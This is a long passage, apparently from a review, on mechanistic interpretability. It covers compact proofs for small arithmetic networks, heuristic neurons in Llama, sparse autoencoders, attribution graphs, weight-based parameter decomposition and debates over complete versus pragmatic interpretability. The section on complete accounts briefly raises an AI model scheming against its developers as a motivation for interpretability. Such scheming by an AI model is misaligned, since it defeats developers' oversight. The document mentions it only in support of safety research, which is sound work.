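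For the main network, the true error was 3 to 5 per cent of the area, depending on the frequency, but the proof guaranteed only that it was below 48 to 70 per cent. Any bound under 100 per cent shows that the explanation captures something, but most of the bound comes from not knowing how the rectangles' errors cancel. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and in those networks the true error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

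Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula fitted the complete network's scores better than the Pizza formula, explaining 98 per cent of the variance compared with 86 per cent. Most neurons carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, which helps exactly where the Pizza fails, when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had seen these second waves but thought they contributed little to the answers. A network can use the Pizza in its main computation and still give scores much like a Clock's.

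Compact proofs have not yet scaled to large models. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main difficulty is writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates a related task for vision models, finding circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a region of inputs. These guarantees are local, unlike those of Gross and colleagues, which cover every input.

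### Narrow rules in language models

No comparable proof exists for a language model's arithmetic, so the evidence comes from experiments on its parts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3, along with Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models questions with two numbers and one of the four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =". To find the parts involved, they copied activations from a model's run on one question into its run on another and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

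In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operation to the end of the question, and non-linear layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. With everything outside this circuit fixed at its average activation, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer on questions the model normally gets right. About 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep most of that performance.

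Many of these neurons respond to a pattern a person can recognise. One is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and no single neuron picks it out as the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". A program matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. It counted a match only when the questions that activated the neuron and those the rule covers overlapped by more than 60 per cent.

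Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy on the questions it covers by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 per cent, and had less effect on other questions. Switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules applied to the particular question, brought Pythia's accuracy close to zero. These tests show that the neurons affect accuracy on the questions their rules cover. They don't show how accurate a calculator built only from the listed rules would be, because the researchers removed neurons without putting the rules in their place, whereas Nanda and colleagues replaced neurons with waves.

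Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a more unified method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a kind of helix, a curve that circles as it moves forward, so a position on it can encode both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle. They propose that the models add by combining two helices with the Clock algorithm. They also used helices to model the inputs of individual neurons as well as larger parts of the network.

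The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. If a neuron's activity rises and falls in a wave that repeats every ten numbers, it will peak at numbers with certain last digits, and a researcher could reasonably record it as a rule about last digits. Someone who examined the modular-addition networks one neuron at a time would likewise find hundreds of narrow rules, although a few waves generate them all. In the dispute over group composition, both teams described single neurons correctly but missed how they combined. So narrow rules for single neurons neither rule out a shorter description at a higher level nor show that one exists. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

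*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, describing the computation in terms of features instead of neurons. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up the last digit of 6 + 9, which is 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. The lookup needs only 100 pairs of digits, whereas a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

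The lookup feature for 6 and 9 covers few pairs of digits but is active in many kinds of text, including tables of astronomical measurements, a column of costs, and academic citations where the model could work out the year by adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9 in one citation, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A description organised by domain would have to list the same arithmetic under astronomy, accounting and publishing. However, the researchers chose this example, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of the mechanism.

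Other work also suggests that language models reuse arithmetic in different settings. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that models turn a word problem into an abstract operation before they calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Counting in cycles is modular addition, for which small networks learn a dedicated method.

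### Why the outcomes might differ

Small transformers can learn a procedure for ordinary addition, so difficulty alone does not explain the difference. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer only on ordinary addition and found that it handles each digit in a parallel stream, with different algorithms for different positions. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) fully verified a small transformer that adds, then placed it inside a larger network, which reused much of the addition circuit when it learned to subtract as well. The form of the input may matter, since the Llama model reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read digits separately might work differently.

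Small networks are also trained on a much larger share of their task than language models are. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on 30 per cent of all possible questions, and Yip and colleagues' networks on 80 per cent. About half a million additions of two whole numbers have a sum of at most 1,000, and a language model is trained only on those that appear in its training text. It also typically goes through most of that text once or a few times, whereas the modular-addition network went through its questions thousands of times before it generalised.

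A language model might therefore replace its narrow rules with a general method if it trained for longer. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of such a change in Pythia. Many of the final rules were already present at the earliest checkpoint they studied, 23,000 steps into training, and the rest appeared gradually until training ended at 143,000 steps. At each checkpoint, the neurons that kept their rules until the end provided on average 79 per cent of the rule neurons' total contribution. But the modular-addition network's answers changed little for thousands of passes before it generalised, so these results don't establish what would happen if Pythia trained for longer.

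Learning other tasks alongside arithmetic could favor either special-case rules or a single algorithm. In a network that only adds, weight decay removes whatever doesn't help with addition. In a language model, arithmetic affects a small share of the predictions, so once rough rules give mostly correct answers, there may be little training pressure to learn a better method. But a model that needs sums in many kinds of text gains more from a shared mechanism, as the lookup feature for 6 and 9 suggests.

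Spare capacity does not explain why some networks learn one algorithm and others learn many special-case rules. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, Nanda and colleagues' network could store about 816,000 bits, while the complete table of sums modulo 113 takes only 87,000. The network could have stored the table nine times over and still learned the rule, so regularisation must have mattered more than a lack of space. The smaller Llama also has spare capacity, since a table of all additions up to 1,000 would fill less than a thousandth of it. Because the two kinds of network differ in so many ways, finding the cause would require changing one thing at a time, for example by training small networks on the same sums with increasing amounts of unrelated text.

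## Building a global description of a language model from local ones

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one feature to add 6 and 9 in astronomy tables, cost columns and citations. If much of a language model works this way, researchers could list its reusable parts once and then explain each input by naming the few parts it uses. Each explanation would be a local summary, and the shared list would be the core of a global description. This works only if the parts exist in the network and aren't artifacts of the method that found them, and if explanations of different inputs fit together.

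### Sparse autoencoders and large dictionaries

Neurons are poor candidates for these parts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder looks for features instead. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a list of feature strengths f(x), usually much longer than x, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂ of the activations:

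f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The non-linear step σ sets most strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, the direction one feature adds to the activations when it is on. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)), where S penalises having many features on and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Adding entries to the dictionary is often the easiest way to reduce the number of active features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active features for a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it doesn't show that blue squares and blue circles are both blue. In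 the limit, a dictionary has one entry for each data point, so only one feature is active at a time, and it reproduces its training data perfectly without capturing any pattern in them.

Researchers call the milder version of this "feature splitting". In one language model, a feature for base64 text (data written as letters and digits) split into three when the dictionary grew. Another dictionary had dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

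Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing dictionaries by description length instead of sparsity. If L_0 of a dictionary's D features are active on a token, and each active feature's strength takes B bits, then describing the token takes at most about L_0(B + log2 D) bits. Larger dictionaries reduce L_0 but increase log2 D, so GPT-2's ordinary dictionary gives a shorter description than either the raw activations or a dictionary with one entry per sequence.

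They also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries that reconstructed the images equally well. A medium-sized dictionary gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Smaller dictionaries had features that looked like dots and fragments, and larger ones had features that looked like whole digits copied from the data.

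We can also use description length to decide whether a combination of features should have its own entry, adding one only if it shortens the description. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10 per cent of inputs, independently of each other. Encoding whether each is present takes 0.938 bits per input on average. Adding an entry for "both A and B" improves sparsity, because the average number of active features falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but it lengthens the description to 0.954 bits. If A and B instead occur together on 8 per cent of inputs, the extra entry shortens the description from 0.938 to 0.685 bits.

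This correction doesn't prevent all unwanted splitting. If the nine coloured shapes are equally common, the same calculation gives 5.5 bits for the six-entry dictionary and 4.5 for the nine-entry one. The calculation assumes each feature is encoded separately, which wastes bits on impossible cases such as a shape with two colours. A code that named one colour and then one shape would take 3.2 bits with either dictionary, and the six-entry dictionary would then give the shorter total description because it has fewer entries. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest something similar for nested concepts, where the code includes "bird" only if "animal" is already on.

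### No dictionary size gives a standard set of features

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features divides into smaller ones). They tested this hope mainly on eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, all for the same layer of GPT-2.

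Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by copying features into it from a larger one. If the smaller dictionary then reconstructed the activations better, the new feature had supplied missing information. If the reconstruction got worse, the new feature duplicated information the dictionary already contained. Features that pointed in a different direction from every existing feature tended to help. By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were missing from the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The reconstruction error was still falling at the largest dictionary size.

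To test whether features could be broken down further, researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a large dictionary. It approximated each entry as a combination of about four items from a list of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein was split into items for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's items, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The items accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the entries, which means that many entries must contain something the shorter list lacks.

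Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain many compounds. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical features exist, and their results do not rule out another method finding them.

### Graphs for single prompts

A dictionary of features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* introduces attribution graphs to show this. It first replaces the model's non-linear layers with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and uses a few active features to predict a layer's output from its input. In the paper's version, a feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. For a given prompt, the method fixes the attention pattern, which determines how much information each token receives from the others. With the pattern fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another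 is a simple product.

According to the documentation for *circuit-tracer*, a software package for drawing these graphs, they connect the input tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens, and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Lindsey and colleagues based their account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 on this kind of analysis.

Graphs for different prompts are hard to combine into a description of the model, partly because the basic graph treats the attention pattern as fixed. It doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, and the pattern will be different on the next prompt. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by also explaining attention patterns in terms of features.

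An attribution graph also records how strongly one feature affected another on one occasion, without giving the rule that connects them. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a model's output from such a graph without the model itself, and they count this as a limitation of their own graphs too. Someone who combined a thousand graphs would still have to work out the rules.

The replacement layers may also compute things differently from the originals. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders for all four non-linear layers of a small language model to match the model's final output. When each transcoder received the original model's activations, as in training, the best set raised the prediction error by only 0.18 nats per token. When each one instead received the output of the transcoders before it, sets trained this way raised the error by 2.9 to 3.5 nats. Transcoders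 trained separately, one layer at a time, did better, but they still worked less well together than alone. Inserting one raised the error by 0.13 to 0.19 nats, and inserting all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99.

### Dividing the weights into parts

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that activation-based methods don't yet provide a canonical way to divide a model into a small set of reusable mechanisms. Some researchers look for the mechanisms in the weights instead, because that is where training stores what a network learns.

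In the method Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, a parameter component is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the network. Suppose a network has learned that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may lie in several layers and also be used for other things, but Braun and colleagues argue that the fact still corresponds to one direction in the space of all possible weights. Moving the weights along that direction should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

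One method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It aims to make each component as simple as possible and to need as few of them as possible on any input. During training, it estimates how much each component matters for an input, keeps only the most important ones, and adjusts these to reproduce the network's original output. A penalty also favours components that involve few directions and few layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, up to a small error. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a model with 67 million weights would contain 670 billion numbers.

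*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by dividing each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece consists of two lists of numbers, V and U. It measures how far the incoming activations point along V, then adds that amount of U to the output. For a 768-by-768 matrix, each piece takes 1,536 numbers, while the full matrix takes 589,824. Pieces from different matrices can later be grouped into full components.

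Bushnaq and colleagues extended this into a method they call VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition) and applied it to a complete language model. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

where c numbers the pieces and Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. A piece with importance 1 has to stay at full strength. A piece with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and in general the permitted range is from g to 1. The remainder always has importance 0.

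Training rewards low importance values, but the output must stay close to the original while the strengths vary within their permitted ranges. The program either draws the strengths at random or runs an adversarial search for those that move the output furthest from the original.

### Why pieces must be removable in any combination

Checking that the important pieces reproduce the output when all the others are removed is not enough. Bushnaq and colleagues' lookup table, which has a separate set of invented weights for each training input, would pass this check. Each set counts as important only on its own input. One more piece, equal to the network's weights minus all the invented sets, counts as unimportant on every input. The pieces then add up to the network's weights, each input needs only one piece, and every output is right.

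In the smallest example, a network has a single weight, which multiplies its input by 2, and we want to explain its outputs on the inputs 1 and 3. We create one piece equal to 2 for the input 1 and another equal to 2 for the input 3. The pieces must add up to 2, so the remaining piece is −2.

On the input 1, the first piece alone gives the right output, 2, and so do all three pieces together. So the decomposition passes both when we remove every unimportant piece and when we remove none. But if we remove only the −2 and keep the piece for the input 3, the weight becomes 4 and the output is wrong. If unimportant pieces did nothing on this input, removing the −2 would make no difference. The decomposition that passes every test is a single piece of 2, important on both inputs, which is what the network contains.

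The same requirement discourages feature splitting. If a method divides one mechanism into many narrow versions and marks only one as important at a time, some combinations will switch on several versions at once. The output then becomes too large or points in the wrong direction.

It also provides the condition for joining two explanations. Let S_1 be the set of pieces that are important on input x_1, S_2 the set for x_2, and f(x | S) the output on x when only the pieces in S are present. The explanations can be joined if

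f(x_1 | S_1) ≈ f(x_1 | S_1 ∪ S_2) and f(x_2 | S_2) ≈ f(x_2 | S_1 ∪ S_2)

where S_1 ∪ S_2 contains every piece in either set. This follows from removability. On x_1, any piece that belongs only to S_2 is unimportant, so keeping it is one of the permitted choices and should leave the output about the same. The same reasoning applies to x_2, and to any further inputs.

The lookup table fails this condition. In the one-weight example, joining the explanations for the inputs 1 and 3 gives a weight of 4, which is wrong for both.

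### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on their four-layer model with 67 million weights, trained on The Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million of the weights, and left out the matrices that convert tokens into activations and back. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were noticeably used. On average, 205 pieces had some importance for each token.

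How well the pieces replace the model depends on which ones are included. The table's last column gives the share of the model's original training after which it had the same error as the pieces.

| Pieces present | Error (nats per token) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random strengths within the permitted ranges | 2.84 | 27% |
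| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The complete set of pieces is therefore close to the original, but the short account for each token loses quite a lot. An increase of 0.23 nats matters because most of a language model's training goes into gains of this size.

A piece contains 1,536 numbers if it comes from an attention matrix and 3,840 if it comes from another matrix. The local description for an average token uses 205 pieces, so it contains between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1 to 3 per cent as many as the original matrices. The global description lists all 9,972 pieces and contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, so it may be no shorter than the 28 million weights it replaces. The reduction varies by layer. In the second layer, 848 pieces with about 2.4 million numbers replace 7.1 million weights.

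Identifying which pieces matter on a new input also requires a selector network, which here has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model. The selector isn't needed when all the pieces are used together. So VPD has provided short local descriptions that draw on a shared list of pieces, but not yet a short global description in the sense of a two-part code.

VPD compared more favourably with transcoders. With each method's usual training, VPD had a lower error for the same number of active parts. VPD lost this advantage when both methods were trained on the same objective, and the best transcoders then did better under the conditions they had been trained for. But the error VPD added stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 however the researchers combined the layers, whereas the transcoders' error rose sharply under conditions they had not been trained for.

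The researchers also tested for feature splitting by varying the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972. Transcoders used nearly all their available features, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. This is good evidence that VPD does not keep dividing pieces just because more are available.

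Another comparison is less convincing. In a transcoder with 4,000 features, 57 per cent of the features had more than one close match in the larger version, which suggests that they had split. For VPD, the figure was 2.7 per cent between the smallest and largest decompositions. However, VPD's pieces often have no close match at all from one run to another, so the low figure may partly reflect missing matches rather than less splitting.

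The researchers measured this instability by rerunning the method with different random seeds. They compared each piece with the most similar one in another run, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity was 0.52 for the directions that pieces read from and 0.48 for those they write to, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 or 0.61, depending on their design. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions, much as tiny logic networks have many valid explanations. VPD may therefore determine roughly how many pieces a network has, but not which pieces they are.

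### What an incomplete local account can hide

One of the researchers' case studies shows why a local account needs a strict test. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. The researchers searched for the smallest set of pieces that would predict the bracket with all the others switched off, and found one with only 14 pieces. That set failed completely when an adversary chose the strengths of the other pieces. A stricter search on the shorter text "< u" produced a graph with 162 pieces.

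The stricter test also showed more accurately which parts the model depends on. Removing the relevant attention outputs in the second layer of the full model cut the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. With all the unimportant pieces switched off, the same removal left the probability near 1, as if that layer didn't matter. When those pieces were given adversarial strengths instead, the probability fell to 0.021. A small circuit can therefore predict the right token but misrepresent how the full model does so.

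VPD itself passes the adversarial test only up to a point. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's output moved from the original as the adversary took more steps to search for damaging combinations of unimportant pieces:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats. A model that gave every token in the 50,277-token vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so a long search can make the output much worse than uniform guessing. This means some pieces that count as unimportant can't be safely removed or kept in every combination, so the guarantee behind the joining condition doesn't fully hold.

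But perfect resistance may be the wrong goal. Networks seem to store more circuits than they have neurons, so inactive circuits add small errors that mostly cancel. An adversary can make the total error large by removing every circuit whose error is negative and keeping every one whose error is positive. The proofs by Gross and colleagues had a similar problem, because they had to allow for small errors that all pointed the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues' test limits the adversary by making it use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts, so it is harder to exploit the accidental errors of a single text.

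They have no firm answer to how much resistance is enough, but suggest considering the combinations that someone would actually use. When joining explanations, these are combinations of the important pieces of real inputs. An adversary with 320 steps can find far stranger ones. Measuring how the error grows as one joins the explanations of two, ten or a thousand inputs would be more informative than either end of the table.

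### Measuring the simplicity of a piece

The method also needs a way to tell whether a piece is simple, since otherwise the entire network could count as one piece that is important on every input. A rank-one piece is not necessarily simple. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network in which eight separate circuits share a neuron and their sum is still a rank-one matrix, so a single piece could contain all eight. That piece would be important whenever any of the circuits was, so a penalty on total importance would not favor separating them.

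They therefore add a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a piece is used. For a piece that is fully important on n tokens, it is proportional to n log2(1 + n). By this formula, one piece used on 1,000 tokens gets a penalty of 9,967, while two pieces used on 500 tokens each get a total of 8,969, so the penalty favors two separate pieces. The researchers justify this by arguing that a piece used more often has to be specified more precisely, which takes more bits. But they chose the formula mostly by trial and error, because they had no general measure of simplicity.

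A similar choice arises when they group pieces into larger components. Their formula for the cost of a grouping is

Σ s_i (log2 k + α r_i)

where k is the number of groups, s_i is how often group i is used and r_i is the number of pieces in it. The first term is the cost of naming the groups used on each input when the reader already has the full list. The second is the cost of describing their contents to a reader who has only that one input to explain. Large groups make the first term smaller and the second larger.

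α therefore sets how much the description suits someone reading all of it over someone reading one part. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, the formula favours merging two equally common pieces if each is used on more than about 60 per cent of the tokens that use the other. With α = 60, the threshold rises to about 90 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and rarely used the groups because they could usually interpret single pieces. The formula doesn't determine which value of α is right, so even a perfect decomposition would leave open how large its parts should be.

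### Joining explanations and separating skills

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) tested joining local descriptions more directly. Its version of the method explains the model's behavior only on a chosen set of inputs and puts everything else in the model into one large remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied it to the same four-layer model with two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd".

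If explanations combine properly, decomposing both prompts together should give the pieces for the first plus the pieces for the second. Of the 77 pieces in the joint decomposition, 18 matched pieces from the numpy decomposition only, 19 matched pieces from the pandas decomposition only, and 32 seemed to serve both. The other eight had no strong match. So about 90 per cent of the joint pieces matched pieces from the separate decompositions, though the two prompts are almost the same.

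On the same two prompts, the full decomposition used a very different number of pieces, 1,708. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that the method can merge two mechanisms into one piece if they are always active together, in constant proportions, in the chosen inputs, even though other inputs would show that they are separate. The number of parts in an explanation therefore depends on which other inputs it must also cover. The joining condition applies to explanations that use pieces from one decomposition, so it doesn't imply that a thousand separately made explanations would add up to the full one.

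The method also has to account for the model's other inputs to avoid side effects. On a larger, 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey compared their method with one trained only on the two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Both methods reproduced the right completions. But removing any piece found by the simpler method badly disrupted the model's output on unrelated text, while removing certain pieces found by their method erased "np" or "pd" with hardly any other effect. Swapping two pairs of output directions even made the model complete the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np".

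Broader skills are harder to separate. Vigouroux and Sharkey searched for everything the four-layer model uses to predict CSS, the language that styles web pages, and found 1,638 pieces. The search took about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model made of only these pieces behaved fairly similarly to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tried, and on English the model mostly predicted "the".

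These 1,638 pieces are nearly enough for CSS, but many are also active on other text, so removing them all would damage other abilities. A smaller number are highly specific, such as one active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing these affected only CSS. The account may also be incomplete, because if a model has two mechanisms for the same job, the method can explain the output with one and leave the other in the remainder. This happened in a toy network that Vigouroux and Sharkey built with duplicate mechanisms, and they found preliminary evidence of it in the CSS decomposition.

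*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about skills. Eric Michaud and colleagues tried to turn large general models into small specialised ones by pruning, which means deleting parts the skill doesn't need. They found that skills often don't correspond exactly to a set of prunable parts. A description organised by skill would then have to mention some parts several times or put the shared parts in their own section.

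Michaud and colleagues also found that a network sometimes can't learn a narrow skill efficiently from narrow data. In their experiments on an artificial task, some skills depended on simpler ones, and training on broad data taught the simpler skills first, which greatly sped up learning. When skills build on one another, a local summary of an advanced skill has to describe the simpler skills it uses or refer to a description elsewhere.

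Michaud and colleagues tried to make skills easier to separate with a form of regularisation that moves the wanted skills into parts of the network that can be kept while it unlearns the rest. Like the training of sparse transformers, this changes the network to make it easier to describe. How well a model divides into separate skills may therefore depend partly on its training.

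## Which kind of description serves which purpose

How far researchers should merge local accounts into a global one depends on what they want to do with the result. Some want to account for everything a network computes. Others think a network has several good descriptions and that the purpose determines which to use. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had stopped aiming for a complete account and begun to judge its work by whether it solved practical problems.

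### The case for a complete account

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the most demanding aim, which is to specify a network's whole computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode (an outline of a program written for people to read). The main reason to attempt this is safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers who don't understand a model's mechanisms can't predict its harmful behaviours and so struggle to rule them out. A local summary helps little, because someone who knows exactly how a model answers medical questions may have no idea how it writes code. The online post *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that such ambitious work might guarantee, for example, that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs.

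Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study of sparse transformers, defended the aim of a complete description in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Gao compares interpretability to debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values, rerun the program and learn a little each time. With a debugger, which can pause the program and display anything inside it, the programmer often sees at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects a similar benefit when outward behaviour can't separate two hypotheses, for example when a model may be scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from present models. Someone who knows why a software fix works has a better chance of foreseeing when it will fail than someone who changed settings until the software worked.

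Researchers can measure progress towards this aim. In one test, they replace a model's activations with those that the explanations of its features imply, then check how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use less strict ones. Gao notes that a circuit published in 2022 for a simple language task had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The circuits in sparse transformers explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work, because researchers built those models from scratch to be interpretable. Gao accepts that fully understanding a network may be impossible.

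One reader of Gao's post thinks it probably is, because a person can't hold all the detail a model has absorbed from the world. A person might instead look up only the detail needed for one question, but the reader objects that a perfect answer would also require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. If the reader is right, being certain about one behaviour can require examining the whole network.

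Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether small sets of inputs, each with its own mechanistic explanation, could cover all the relevant data even when no global explanation exists. Something similar happens in geometry, where a short piece of a Möbius strip (a band joined after a half twist) has two sides, but the whole strip has only one. A network's outputs always fit together, because the network computes a single function. The vocabulary of the explanations might not, if a feature had one meaning in one domain and a different meaning in the next, and no translation worked everywhere. Parameter components that meet the joining condition would avoid this problem, because the same components would apply to every input.

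### The blueprint and the engine

Some researchers think it is too early to argue about complete descriptions. In an online discussion, one of them compared people who study language models to a 17th-century scholar looking at a modern car. A list of every plate and cable would not help the scholar much, because the scholar has no idea how such a thing could move. The principle of the combustion engine would explain this. The researcher wanted a similar explanation for language models, in the form of a sketch of a program that could talk and that someone could write by hand rather than train.

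A second participant doubted that this sketch exists. A language model may have no central mechanism, in which case a short sketch would be disappointing and only a tremendously complex account would explain much. A third, who had worked on the compact proofs, thought the first had chosen the wrong thing to shorten. In the third participant's view, researchers should start with a record of every step the network takes on every training example, and understanding comes from compressing that record. Similarly, a scholar who knew that sparks ignite fuel could eventually be convinced by a frame-by-frame account of the car's motion, and would then only have to make it short enough to grasp. For networks, the equivalent facts are the additions and multiplications, which researchers already know.

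The participants also discussed a possible test case, small models trained on simple children's stories. One model with a single layer and 21 million weights writes mostly grammatical English, but its plots wander. A two-layer version is noticeably more coherent. Some participants suspected that the single-layer model relies mainly on statistics about which words follow which. If so, a complete description of it would be a long list of parts with no central mechanism.

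A principle and a blueprint also have different uses. Combustion explains why cars in general can move, but a mechanic who wants to know why one car pulls to the left needs the details of that car. In a two-part code, the principle would be a short general rule that leaves much to the corrections. Someone who wants to know why networks can talk at all can ignore the corrections, but someone looking for a dangerous fault may find it in them.

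### Several accounts for several purposes

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for the "One True Decomposition" of a network. They point to the life sciences, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any level as the real one. An account of a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while an account of the neuron has to explain that firing in terms of ion channels. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. By that standard, feature splitting in sparse autoencoders is not necessarily a defect, because coarse features may suit one purpose and fine ones another.

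Two vocabularies for describing a model can both be useful, because a circuit that is simple in one may be complicated in the other. Interpretability researchers have discussed a hypothetical language model that represents 1,000 animals as combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. A circuit that looks up facts about elephants has one input when described in terms of animals, but up to 50 in terms of attributes. A circuit that uses size, whether of animals or houses, has one input in terms of attributes, but up to 1,000 in terms of animals.

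This is a good argument against describing all the activations with one dictionary. It is a weaker argument against a single description of the network, which could list the circuits and describe each one in its own vocabulary. Researchers who decompose weights instead of activations hope to produce such a description.

Hu and colleagues agree that the right level of description depends on what one wants to explain, but they treat the choice of level as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. For instance, a researcher who finds a neuron that seems to represent some variable can check whether the variable is still readable from the other neurons. If it is, the neuron alone may be the wrong unit.

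### Usefulness before completeness

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) why the team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole models. The team's longer statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choosing a "proxy task", which can be measured on a current model and tracks progress on that problem. It then advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

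The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. In 2024 it spent much of its time reducing their error in reconstructing activations, but it could not say what a given reduction would make possible. It learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, the researchers expected classifiers built from sparse features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team concluded that they are a worse choice when researchers already know what they want to study and can build a data set for it.

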